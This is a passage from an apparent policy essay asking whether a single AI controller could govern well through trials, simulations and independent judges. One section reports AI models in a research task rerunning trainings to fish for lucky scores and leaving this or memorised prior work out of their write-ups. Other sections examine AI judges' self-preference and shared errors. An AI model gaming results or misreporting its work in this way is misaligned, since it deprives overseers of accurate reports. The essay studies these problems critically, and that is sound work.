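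People can also respond differently to a temporary trial than they would to a permanent policy. A block of flats lasts for decades, so a developer in one of the thousand towns will consider what the building rules will be after the five years are up. If the developer expects the old rules to return, the trial will underestimate how much people would build under a permanent change.

Other institutions may work only in combination. For example, an independent court might do little about corruption without a free press to expose it, and vice versa. A controller can test this by dividing its towns into four equal groups that get neither, one, the other or both. But an estimate of how much each adds to the other's effect has twice the standard error of a simple comparison, so even with a thousand towns the controller can reliably detect this extra effect only if it is at least 0.35σ. Ten institutions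 that a town can either have or lack make 1,024 possible combinations, which is more than the number of towns, so the controller would need a theory about which ones to try. Rival countries try whole combinations all the time, though it is hard to tell which institutions made the difference.

Constitutions are even harder to test in a randomised trial. Half a country can't have a supreme court while the other half has none, just as half a currency union can't have its own interest rate. The controller could give each town its own constitution, but it could still overrule every town's courts, so the trial couldn't show whether courts can restrain a ruler. The world's roughly 200 countries offer poor evidence on such questions because they are few and differ in many ways, but some have courts that have defied their rulers, and a world under one controller would have no such courts.

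### Which questions do trials settle?

Jim Manzi, an American entrepreneur who built a business helping companies run randomised trials, proposed a division of labour between formal trials and informal trial and error in *Uncontrolled* (2012). Butler and Muhlhausen quote his term "causal density", which means the number and complexity of an outcome's possible causes. Trials are useful when causal density is high, because random assignment works even if nobody can list the causes. But according to The New Atlantis, Manzi also wanted governments and markets to stay decentralised, so that people could keep improving things by trial and error where formal trials were impossible. He thought institutions that had survived many generations of such trial and error contained knowledge that nobody had written down.

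Manzi suggested that the federal government excuse states from its rules if they agreed to test their alternatives rigorously. A controller could allow local variation by offering its towns the same deal. In Manzi's version, though, states could still keep or drop many of their policies for their own reasons, whatever the trials found.

He also concluded from past trials that most new policies fail, and that those that change people's incentives succeed more often than those that try to improve their skills or attitudes. If most policies fail, a single successful trial is weak evidence that a policy works. Suppose a controller tests 100 policies, of which ten work well enough for it to have an 80% chance of detecting each one. It should expect to find eight of them, along with about two useless policies that look good by luck. It could rule out most of the useless ones by retesting all ten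 in new towns, which is easy for a controller with a thousand towns and very hard for fifty independent states.

Trials are most reliable for a single, reversible change whose effects appear within a few years and stay mostly where the change was made. One Medicare pilot required ambulance companies to get approval before making repeated non-emergency trips, such as taking patients to dialysis. It saved about $1 billion in five years, and by August 2022 it covered every state. Much of government consists of choices like this, including how to schedule police patrols, word tax letters or process building permits. A controller could make thousands of them better than rival governments do. It would learn much less from trials about pensions, currencies or how to limit its own power.

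## Could simulation stand in for real trials?

A controller could test a pension law, a currency or a constitution on a simulated society in an afternoon, and no real person would suffer if it failed. It could also run the same society with and without the change, which is impossible in a real trial. But the results are useful only if simulated people respond roughly as real people would. Researchers either write rules for how the simulated people behave or ask a language model to play them.

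### Societies that run on rules

In an agent-based model, a programmer creates many simulated households and firms, called agents, and gives each one characteristics and a few rules of behaviour. The computer then runs the simulation in rounds. In each round, the agents respond to current conditions, and their combined actions change the conditions for the next round.

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) describes a simulated market of this kind with 140 firms. When a good's price is twice the median, households buy about a third less of it than they would at the median price. Firms produce more when they expect a larger profit margin, and prices rise where demand exceeds supply. The final prices result from ten rounds of these reactions and are not programmed in advance. To test a policy such as a new tax, researchers can add it to the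 rules, run the model many times with different random numbers, and compare the results with and without it.

Agents can also learn. In *The AI Economist* (2021), simulated workers learned to do their best for themselves after tax, while a simulated government learned to set taxes that scored well on a measure of social welfare. The workers first practised under random taxes, and then both sides learned together. In one very simple economy, the simulated government found the tax schedule that economists already knew was best. In a more complex economy, it did better than the standard schedules, even though the workers discovered ways to game the taxes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that this ranking depends on the chosen welfare measure and on people having no responses outside the model. For example, a simulation that leaves out emigration can't show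 whether a tax would make workers leave.

### Societies of language models

The other method is to give a language model a description of a person and ask what that person would do. In *Generative Agents* (2023), 25 such characters lived in a simulated village for two days. The program stored each character's memories, and the model used them to draw general conclusions and plan the character's day. News spread through the village, and the characters made new acquaintances. Later simulations have had 10,000 to 100,000 agents, according to *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026), though they have usually given the agents a setting to act in rather than a working economy.

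These agents' behaviour comes from the text the model trained on, so nobody has to write rules for it, and a simulation can contain things its user never thought of. But that text leaves out much of the unspoken skill Hayek had in mind.

A short description also leaves out most of what makes a person distinctive. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to fix this by having an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. A language model then used each transcript to imitate that person. The original version of the study reported that the imitations predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately as people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. The researchers have since repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic.

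| How the answer was predicted | Share of survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Everyone's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographics alone | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Knowing someone's age, sex, race and politics was hardly better than assuming that everyone gives the most common answer. The interviews and surveys helped a lot, except in economic games played for real money, where the simulated people stuck too closely to whatever choice paid most.

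Governments have started to use simulated people for small jobs. GovTech Singapore's *Before It Goes Public* describes Echo, a tool that uses AI personas to help officials notice, before releasing a message, how the public might misread it. This seems sensible, since officials can ignore a silly reaction. Using simulated people to choose laws would require much more accuracy.

### How well do they predict real responses?

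A digital twin is a simulation of one person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between a person's answers and their twin's averaged only 0.20. The full set of twins estimated the average person's answer about as well as a survey of ten people would.

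The twins' answers were too similar to one another, too well informed, and more favorable to technology than those of the people they imitated. For example, the twins gave answers that were more accepting of hiring by algorithm, and they rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. This bias would be a problem if an AI controller used twins to find out how people felt about being governed by AI.

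Park and colleagues got better results, perhaps because they had interviews and a newer model, or because they used a standard survey while Peng and colleagues ran new studies. But *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that digital twins estimated American public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Its companion report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), found that the twins also exaggerated the differences between groups and made some opinions look almost universal.

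A controller, though, mostly needs to know how a policy would change what people do, and a simulation could predict that correctly even if it got their opinions wrong. In the best-known success, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 American survey experiments. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.81 across the 156 comparisons that interested the original researchers.

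Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, applied a stricter test to the same predictions. A prediction passed if they could be confident that it was within 0.2 standard deviations of the true effect. GPT-4 passed on 58 of the 156 comparisons, but on 42 of those, a forecaster who always predicted no effect would have passed too. Luck would have produced only one or two of the other 16 passes, so GPT-4's predictions did contain some information about the effects. GPT-4 was much better at ranking effects than at estimating their size. When the researchers rescaled its predictions using the other experiments, it passed on 76 comparisons.

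Rescaling works only if the errors are consistent, and they don't seem to be. When Park and colleagues ran five experiments on their simulated people, the effects were typically about five times too large. Shao and colleagues found the opposite problem when they simulated two experiments that told people how many others supported action on climate change. Real people's beliefs about social norms moved by 0.351 standard deviations, while those of participants simulated by Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved by only 0.065. A controller that had learned to shrink simulated effects would have made this error worse.

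Simulations are also less reliable at reproducing interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. *The AI interviewer* describes a GPT-4 replication of 154 psychology experiments in which the model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. This makes simulation less suitable for testing institutions that work only in combination, such as independent courts and a free press.

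Simulating a whole society may even work less well than asking the model to predict the result directly. *Bias Cascade* (2026) compared the two methods on 30 social experiments, and the models predicted the direction of effects better than their simulations reproduced them. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, correctly predicted 78% of results from 276 real-world experiments, but did worse on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

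These results are good enough for choosing what to test on real people. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated groups that discussed foreign policy and recommended using simulation for this purpose. Their simulated effects were in the same direction as the human ones in five of six comparisons.

Screening proposals by simulation could be very valuable if the simulations were accurate. Suppose a controller has a thousand independent proposals whose quality follows a bell curve, and it picks the one with the best simulated score. If simulated scores have a correlation of 0.8 with true quality, its pick will on average be 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. Picking the best of fifty proposals through flawless real trials would average 2.25. If the correlation is only 0.3, the controller's pick will average 0.97, slightly worse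 than the best of four found through flawless trials. GPT-4's correlation of 0.81 came from studies in which people read short texts and answered questions. Nobody knows what the correlation would be for housing laws, and proposals from one designer wouldn't be independent, as this calculation assumes.

### The planner that beat the market

Fernández Salguero's simulated market was part of a contest with a central planner, which is close to the comparison we want. Each simulated world has 150 sectors, and the planner's estimates of demand are off by about 3% on average. The planner also knows how much each sector uses of every other sector's output. Making steel takes electricity, for example, and making electricity takes steel. If **A** is the table of these requirements and **d** is what final users want, total output **x** has to satisfy

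**x** = **Ax** + **d**, so **x** = (**I** − **A**)⁻¹**d**

The planner solves this equation, limits production to each sector's capacity, and gives priority to essential goods. A separate part of the program then adds up eleven kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality, corruption and rights violations, and repeats the sum with different weights.

The planner's average loss was 0.10, compared with 0.31 for the ordinary market and 0.27 for a second market with smoother prices and more protection against shortages. The planner beat both markets in all fifteen worlds and under every set of weights, and did so again in a hundred extra worlds.

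Fernández Salguero then audited the program and found that much of the contest was unfair. The program assigns 140 firms at random to 150 sectors, so we should expect about 59 sectors to get none. In the world the audit examined, 61 sectors (41%) had no firm and new firms could not enter, whereas the planner covers every sector. The program also counts all the planner's output as reaching final users, even steel used to make electricity. Most of the unfair features help the planner, but a few help the market, whose firms can produce goods without buying any inputs.

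The program also sets the planner's rights violations to zero whatever the planner does. An automated adversary searched for conditions in which the planner would fail, with a large reward for finding rights violations, but it could therefore never have found any.

Innovation appears only as a penalty, so nobody in these worlds can invent a product or a better way to make one. The program also gives the planner an average of the local information hidden in each region, knowledge that Hayek thought no planner could collect. Fernández Salguero concluded that the benchmark shows that the software works, not that planning is better. A defender of markets could just as easily have written a program that produced the opposite result.

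A simulation ranks policies using an objective and a causal model that its author chose. Extra runs don't correct flaws in either, because every run shares them. Language models reduce the problem, since their users don't write the agents' behaviour, but somebody still decides what the agents can do and which outcomes count. *PolicySim* (2026), for instance, uses a simulated social network to help optimise a platform's policies, but only against a reward that the designers chose. Rival governments would at least choose different objectives and make different mistakes in their models. A single controller should probably commission several independent teams to build its simulations.

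### What happens when people see the policy coming?

A simulation that fits the past perfectly can still fail when a government uses it to choose a new policy. People's behaviour depends partly on what they expect the government to do, so a pattern that held under one policy may disappear under another. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made this argument, known as the Lucas critique, about the statistical models of his day.

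Suppose a government announces a surprise tax amnesty, and half the people who owe back taxes pay. A model fitted to that episode would predict the same gain each time if the government held an amnesty every five years. But people who expect another amnesty have less reason to pay on time, so regular amnesties might lower revenue.

Agents that learn, like the workers in *The AI Economist*, partly address this problem because they work out a new response to each tax. *LLM Economist* (2025), which searches for good tax policies in a society of language-model personas, also claims to mitigate the Lucas critique by letting the personas vote regularly on who sets the taxes. That claim seems too generous, because voting gives the personas influence over policy but doesn't show that they would react to an unfamiliar tax as real people would.

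Rule by a single controller would be a very unfamiliar policy. What language models are trained on about human behaviour was written by people who could usually hope to outlast their government or leave it. Only novelists have described life under a ruler that no one on Earth can resist or escape.

Residents might also try to influence their own simulations. Park and colleagues paid their interviewees $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys, and the interviewees had little reason to mislead anyone. If they had known that a government would consult their simulations to choose its laws, some would have exaggerated their grievances.

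### Checking simulations against reality

A controller can test its simulations by holding back the results of some real trials and seeing whether the simulations predict them. It can then rely on simulation only where it predicts well. With a thousand towns, it would have far more trials to check against than anyone has now, and it could use them to correct its models. This may be enough for routine policies.

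Without real trials to compare a simulation against, researchers often check whether the simulated people give realistic answers. Li and Ji (2026) found that this is a poor substitute in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*. They simulated 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in tests of 11 ways to change views and behaviour on climate change. The predicted effects were barely more accurate in countries where the simulated answers were more realistic (the correlation was 0.10). When the researchers chose the instructions that gave the most realistic answers, the predicted effects became less accurate in eight of nine cases.

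The largest errors were about behaviour. The correlation between believing in climate change and acting on it was 0.39 among people simulated by GPT-4o-mini but only 0.11 among real people, so the simulation overstated how closely people's actions follow their beliefs. Li and Ji used three small, older models, and the best current ones may do better.

Real trials can also be too imprecise to check a simulation. By Shao and colleagues' formula, confirming a prediction to within 0.1 standard deviations takes at least 540 participants with the treatment and 540 without, even if the prediction matches the result exactly. In a trial of a town-wide policy, each town counts as one participant, so the controller would need about 1,080 towns to check a single prediction, unless good records made the trial more precise. A margin of 0.2 standard deviations would require about 270 towns.

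The trials also have to be new, because a language model may have been trained on the results of old ones. Peng and colleagues tested whether digital twins tend to stick with whichever option is already selected, as people do. The twins did so strongly in a famous version of the experiment, but not in a new one. A controller could avoid this problem by keeping its recent results out of the models' training data.

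Some policies have no real outcomes against which to test a simulation. Correctly predicting the effects of bus fares in a thousand towns doesn't show that a simulation can predict the effects of a new constitution, a world currency, or a pension law after fifty years. Real trials also handle these questions badly, so the controller would rely most on simulation where it had the fewest ways to check the results.

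### Could simulated people be harmed?

Peng and colleagues mention that one attraction of simulated people is that researchers can put them through harmful situations "without ethical risk". That is probably true of today's digital twins, which answer a questionnaire and then stop, but it may not remain true as simulations become more detailed.

A controller studying what ten years of unemployment does to a person would need more than survey answers. It might need simulated people who remember, plan, form attachments to one another and react to losses over many years. Philosophers disagree about whether any computer program can have experiences. If some can, a program that reproduces in detail how a person comes to despair could plausibly be one of them, and running it might harm the simulated person.

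Many predictions don't require simulating people in detail. An insurer can estimate how many widowers will die within a year without simulating their grief, and a controller could often rely on similar statistics. Detailed simulation is harder to avoid when the controller has to predict how people experience their lives, such as whether those living under a law are content or have just stopped complaining.

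If simulated people did have interests, simulation would lose its main advantage over real trials, which is that failures hurt nobody. Testing a hundred laws, each on a thousand simulated towns of 10,000 people, would involve a billion simulated lives, many of them under laws the controller later rejected. Campbell thought that policy experiments should use no procedure that would be unacceptable in regular government, and that rule would seem to cover simulated people who could neither refuse to take part nor leave. A cautious controller could keep its simulations crude, accept that they would miss much of what makes a life go well or badly, and ask volunteers in real towns about what the simulations missed.

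## Who would judge the results?

A controller can use real trials to correct its simulations only if somebody scores those trials accurately. The largest record of experiments run from one centre comes from China. Since 1980, its central government has tried hundreds of policies in selected places and decided for itself which worked.

### How China's pilots work

In *Experimentation under Hierarchy* (2008), the political scientist Sebastian Heilmann described how local officials in China try out policies, but the central government decides which trials to encourage and which results the rest of the country should copy. The Chinese Communist Party first worked this way in the 1940s, when it couldn't carry out land reform everywhere at once. Deng Xiaoping and his colleague Chen Yun made it standard practice in the 1980s and 1990s.

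A pilot often starts when a few local governments try a policy on their own. If a ministry in Beijing likes the idea, it publishes guidelines and either names some provinces, cities or counties as "experimentation points" or asks for volunteers. Each place then publishes its own plan, and the ministry may add more places in later rounds. If the ministry judges the policy a success, it presents some sites as models and eventually makes the policy national. Officials call this moving "from point to surface". If the policy disappoints, it usually stops spreading, and the government seldom announces that it has failed.

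For example, China began testing carbon trading in 2011 in five cities and two provinces, all among the most developed parts of the country. The policy went national in 2021 after that single round of pilots. Unlike the secret contract in Xiaogang, the pilots had official approval.

### Richer places and extra money

In the most thorough study of the system, *Policy Experimentation in China*, published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Wang and Yang (2025) concluded that the pilots mostly took place in unrepresentative places, that local politicians made special efforts during them, and that the central government did not fully allow for either. The detailed figures are in the working paper, Wang and Yang (2021), which reached the same conclusions. The two economists collected 19,812 government documents from 1980 to 2020 and identified 633 experiments begun by 98 central ministries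 and commissions.

In 80.7% of the experiments, the chosen places were richer on average than the places left out. If the places had been chosen by lottery, the figure would have been about 50%. The difference was statistically significant at the 10% level in about half of the experiments, compared with about a tenth expected by chance.

The national planning commission had said that pilot sites "should be fairly representative", so the bias was not official policy. Simpler experiments had slightly more biased sites than complicated ones, so the need for capable local governments to carry out complicated policies does not seem to explain the bias. Pilots meant only as showcases for policies the government had already decided to adopt do not seem to explain it either, because the bias was larger for policies whose future was uncertain, which are the ones a government most needs to test properly.

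Wang and Yang traced nearly half of the bias to the interests of the people involved. Local politicians who took part in a successful experiment were 22.3% more likely to be promoted, and prefectures whose leaders had better career prospects took part in more experiments. When someone who had worked in a province became a minister, the ministry assigned that province 28.8% more experiments.

Local governments testing a policy also spent almost 5% more in its field, such as agriculture or infrastructure. The increase was larger where politicians had more to gain. When a policy went national, places outside the pilot did not raise spending in the same way, so they got the policy without the extra money that had helped it succeed.

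### How a land windfall reveals the error

This would matter little if the central government had corrected for it. Wang and Yang tested whether it did by looking for lucky events that could improve a pilot's results but were unrelated to the policy.

Chinese counties earn money by converting farmland to other uses. How much they earn depends partly on the terrain, because steep land is hard to build on, and partly on national interest rates, which affect the demand for property. A change in interest rates therefore affects the income of a flat county more than that of a hilly one. That difference is not evidence of whether a farm insurance scheme on trial in the flat county works well.

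If a windfall doubled a participating county's land revenue in a given year, the policy on trial there became 2.9 percentage points more likely to be adopted nationally, although a judge who allowed for luck would have ignored the windfall.

The other test used cases where a new party secretary took over a prefecture partway through an experiment. A newcomer who was younger than the predecessor, or had more room to rise, had more reason to make the trial succeed. If the newcomer's career incentive was one standard deviation stronger, the policy became 7.1 percentage points more likely to go national. Changes of party secretary before the experiment had no such effect.

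These tests can't show what anyone in Beijing was thinking. An ambitious new official might have lobbied for the policy instead of improving the trial's results, and a county with a windfall might have shown that the policy worked when properly funded. But neither the lobbying nor the well-funded success would be a good reason to impose the policy on counties with less money and less ambitious officials.

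The error seems to have caused large economic losses. Wang and Yang estimated that the policies' effects on local economic growth were 74% smaller at national rollout than in the pilots. Differences between places probably explain some of that fall. The exaggeration was greater in pilots with richer sites or keener officials, so a worse policy could rank above a better one. If it had been the same in every pilot, the government could have divided all the results by four and still chosen the best policies. The policies that went national also did more for places that resembled the pilot sites, which tended to be rich already.

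### What the hierarchy made possible

The same hierarchy also let China run so many experiments. The central government could order places to take part, protect officials who experimented, and spread a success across the country. Heilmann argued that a succession of experiments helped reforms of state-owned companies overcome powerful interests and ideological opposition. The prospect of promotion, which distorted the results, also encouraged officials to volunteer and work hard. Wang and Yang thought competition for promotion could push China into running too many experiments, whereas rival governments tend to run too few.

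The central government also rejected many policies that had looked promising enough for a ministry to test. About 46% of the experiments never led to a national policy. One of these tested giving counties more control over their budgets. It seemed to help growth in the early rounds, which were nearly all in richer counties. Later rounds included many poor counties, where it seemed to do harm, and Wang and Yang estimated that its overall effect across the country would have been about zero. The experiment ended in 2015 without a national rollout. Whatever the reason, testing the policy in more kinds of county had revealed a problem that the first rounds missed.

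Wang and Yang did not compare China's record with what would have happened without pilots, and a biased test may still be much better than none. But competing governments may have less trouble with unrepresentative trials. DellaVigna and Kim found only a limited tendency for the American states that lead in adopting new laws to be better off than the rest. The number of new Chinese experiments peaked at 76 in 2013 and had nearly halved by 2020, during what *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026) describes as a turn towards central control.

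### Would AI administrators be more honest?

A controller that used AI systems to run its thousand towns might avoid much of the trouble China had. An AI administrator has no retirement age and no minister to please. The controller could assign policies by lottery, fix each town's budget in advance and adjust the results for windfalls. Chinese sites were closer to representative when the central government assigned them than when it invited volunteers. Beijing has to offer promotions to make officials work hard, which biases the results. AI administrators might work hard without a reward. Part of China's problem was probably poor statistical analysis, which a capable AI should do better.

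But Beijing was also judging its own experiments, and replacing local politicians with AI wouldn't change that. A government that controls the whole process can bias a trial for its own reasons. Prefectures with recent social or political unrest were less likely to become pilot sites, mainly when the central government chose the sites. That may have been prudent, but it also meant that policies were less likely to be tested where people were most visibly unhappy.

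AI systems can also exaggerate their results, even though they have no career to advance. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises work at the research organisation Epoch AI, where researchers asked two AI models to invent a better way of training language models. Each model could use 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. The researchers then compared the results with a method that people had recently developed and neither model had seen. The method from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. The method from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced no real improvement.

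The models' own write-ups looked better than that. Both models had repeated almost identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. Transcripts of their reasoning show that both recognised this would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also barely acknowledged the existing work their methods drew on.

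An AI administrator could make a useless policy look successful by running many trials and reporting only the best. If each trial of such a policy has a 2.5% chance of producing a statistically significant good result, an administrator that runs twenty trials has about a 40% chance of getting at least one success to report.

This was a single task, and both models now have successors. Owen and Bye were also unsure how much of the behaviour was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. But a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, got its higher score by partly rebuilding the human method, which it seems to have memorised, and it didn't mention that either. The researchers could catch this because they had the transcripts and a human result for comparison, and residents of the thousand towns might have neither.

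*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* used outside judges from the start. AI agents spent six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing on the research questions from two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the agents' work and rejected it both times. These reviewers had answers of their own, so they weren't neutral, but the agents couldn't choose or overrule them.

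### Campbell's law

Campbell's law describes a general version of this problem. Donald Campbell, who proposed the experimenting society, argued in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the number, and the more the number will distort whatever it was supposed to measure. Police under pressure to reduce crime can corrupt the number by recording serious offences as minor ones, and teachers under pressure to raise test scores can distort their teaching by dropping whatever isn't on the test.

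Campbell's law can apply even when nobody lies. The extra spending in China's pilots was real and may well have helped local people, but it made the pilots a poor guide to what the policy would do elsewhere.

The law would apply strongly to a controller's trials, because each result might determine how billions of people live. Random assignment doesn't help, because if administrators in the towns with the new policy pad their results, the padding looks exactly like an effect of the policy. Adding more towns makes the problem worse in one way, since the controller gets a very precise but wrong estimate.

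A sensible controller would have the outcomes measured by people or AI systems that had no part in running the policy. It would use several measures, keep some of them secret until the trial ended, and never reward administrators for good results. These steps would remove much of the pressure on the towns, but none of the pressure on the controller's own analysts, who have to tell it when a policy it designed has failed.

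### Can one AI system judge another?

The controller could give the judging to a separate AI system, but AI judges have biases too, including self-preference, a tendency to be too generous to their own work. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models mark their own and one another's work against criteria that a computer could check, such as whether a program passes a particular test. Some judges were more than 50% more likely to pass failed work by mistake if it was their own.

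GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had the strongest bias toward its own work. On programming tasks, it was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. It was also the most accurate of the 12 judges on those tasks, giving the right verdict 97% of the time, so an employer who compared only overall accuracy would have picked it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that much of what researchers call self-preference is confusion, because a model that gets a question wrong may also be unable to recognise the right answer. To test this, they took questions on which a judge's own answer was wrong or worse than a competitor's, and replaced it with another model's similarly poor answer. Judges often preferred the replacement to the competitor's answer nearly as much as they had preferred their own.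 On average, this uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference in the earlier experiments they repeated, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant once they accounted for it. A smaller bias remained. They mostly tested older models, and Pombal and colleagues say their own result holds after controlling for difficulty.

Whether the judge favors its own work or is merely confused matters less to people living under the policies. A judge that doesn't understand why a housing law failed will approve the law either way, and if the judge is a copy of the system that wrote the law, it will probably have the same misunderstanding.

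Having a different model judge the results isn't enough if it comes from the same company's family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of openly available models judge one another's answers. Each family received between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the other three. Changing the panel's members changed 18.5% of the results compared with a balanced panel, so a controller could influence many verdicts by choosing the judges. The judges were also inconsistent, picking a different winner 55.4% of the time when they saw the same two answers in the opposite order.

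Judges from separate families can still make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges will both accept a false claim. If the judges accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both will accept a fraction

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

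of all false claims. The first term is what independent judges would produce, and the second is the extra from shared mistakes. In one set of tests, the average correlation was 0.36 for judges from the same family and 0.26 for judges from different families. The table uses those two figures with error rates chosen for illustration.

| Each judge's error rate | Correlation between errors | False claims that both accept |
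|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4.0% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |

Picking judges from different model families helps a little, but halving their error rate helps much more. In measurements, two judges from the same family both accepted a false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for two judges from different families. With a different method of reading the models' internal activity, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

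Adding AI judges to a panel helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study by Kohli in which nine leading models together provided about as much independent information as two votes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) warns that as models improve, a panel's shared mistakes may become harder to notice while people rely more on AI judges.

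An auditor can catch some shared mistakes with little effort, and without knowing the right answers, by asking the judges about a claim and its opposite in separate questions. For example, the auditor could ask whether rents rose more in the towns with the new rules, then ask separately whether they rose more in the towns without them. If both judges accept both claims, they must be wrong about at least one. But this check will miss the mistake if the judges accept the false claim and reject the true one.

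Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrate models less accurate than themselves and underrate more accurate ones. An independent judge much less capable than the controller might therefore reject some of its best policies.

Policy trials should be easier to judge than many of these tests, because the judge can look at measured outcomes instead of having to work out the answer alone. But someone still has to decide which towns to leave out because of a flood, whether five years was long enough, and whether lower rents make up for more evictions. A biased or confused judge could easily get those decisions wrong.

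### Who could dismiss the judge?

Accurate judges are useless if they are afraid to report what they find. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) retells a story about Zhao Gao, a chancellor in ancient China who brought a deer before the emperor and called it a horse. The emperor asked the officials whether the chancellor was mistaken. Some said it was a horse, some kept quiet, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later had those who said it was a deer prosecuted, and after that the whole court was terrified of him. The officials could already tell a deer from a horse, so better evidence would not have helped them.

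To be independent, an evaluator has to be free of the experimenter's control. The Congressional Budget Office nearly met this standard when it reported that Medicare's innovation centre had lost money. The office works for Congress, so the centre's managers could not fire its staff.

AI companies' outside evaluators have less freedom. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave it access to the model's unedited reasoning, which outsiders rarely see. But METR (2026) disclosed that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post before publication. OpenAI can't dismiss METR's staff, but it can decide what they see and what they may publish. METR can refuse those terms, and OpenAI has to reckon with rivals, regulators and courts, whereas a single controller could overrule any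 that existed.

A controller that wanted accurate results could still make its experiments much more trustworthy by preregistering each trial, which means publishing beforehand which towns will take part, what it will measure and what result will count as success. If it also had to list every trial it started, it could not quietly repeat one until it succeeded by chance, as the models in Owen and Bye's test did with their training runs. Preregistration doesn't depend on a judge whom the controller could dismiss, because anybody who kept a copy of the plan could compare it with the final report. But the controller could still register a bad plan, such as one that measures rents and ignores evictions, or adopt a policy whose trial had failed.

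Open data would let outsiders repeat the analysis and try other measures. But they would still depend on records from the controller's own systems unless they could run surveys themselves. They would also need somewhere to work and publish. Campbell wanted to pay civil servants to write dissenting reports, but a single controller would be paying their salaries.

The controller could also pay adversarial teams to look for errors in its results. These teams would have to be free to choose where they looked, unlike the automated adversary in Fernández Salguero's simulation, which could never have found a rights violation. If the teams' pay depended on how many errors they found, someone would have to decide which errors were real. Even if the controller fixed a team's budget for twenty years and chose its members by lottery, it could still disband the team before the twenty years were up.

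A separately trained AI judge would be less likely than a copy of the controller to share its mistakes. It would also be the easiest judge to replace, since whoever runs the computers can retrain it. People notice when a government sacks an auditor, but a retrained judge would keep its name and reputation while giving different verdicts. If the controller allowed outsiders to have their own computers, they could prevent this by keeping a copy of the original judge and running it themselves.

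Citizen juries look better by this standard. The controller could draw residents by lottery, let them hear the case for and against a policy, and ask them whether the trial had succeeded. The lottery would keep anyone from choosing favorable jurors, and the jurors would have no career to protect because they would go home afterwards. They would probably make different mistakes from the AI systems, but they would still make many, particularly on technical questions, and they would rely on evidence that AI systems had probably prepared. A jury would be most useful with preregistered trials, data from separate surveyors, and a team assigned to argue against the policy.

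These arrangements would at least make cheating easier to detect, although a very competent government may also be good at hiding failures. Niu compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digitised governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for growth in their AI industries. Such governments may have fewer failures, or they may deal with them internally, so outsiders can't learn from them.

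Jurors also need protection after the verdict. In 1670 an English court fined a jury for acquitting two Quakers, William Penn and William Mead, and jailed the jurors who refused to pay. One of them, Edward Bushel, challenged his imprisonment, and a different court freed him, ruling that judges could not punish jurors for their verdicts. Bushel was able to go to a court that the judges who had jailed him could not overrule.

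## Can an experiment show that its own goal is wrong?

Even honest jurors whom nobody can punish need to know what counts as success. If a controller asks them whether a policy raised incomes, they can catch it exaggerating the rise, but their verdict won't show whether raising incomes was the right goal. So a controller could run perfect trials, report them truthfully and still do great harm by pursuing the wrong goal.

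### Why a trial never tests the goal

Suppose the controller gives each policy *a* a score *U*(*a*), and a trial produces some result *x*. The value of information from the trial is

E[maxₐ E(*U*(*a*) | *x*)] − maxₐ E(*U*(*a*))

The second term is the score the controller expects if it picks the best-looking policy without a trial. The first term is the score it expects if it waits for the trial's result and then picks the policy with the highest expected score, averaged over all the results the trial might produce. The difference is never negative, because the controller can always ignore the result and pick the policy it would have picked without the trial.

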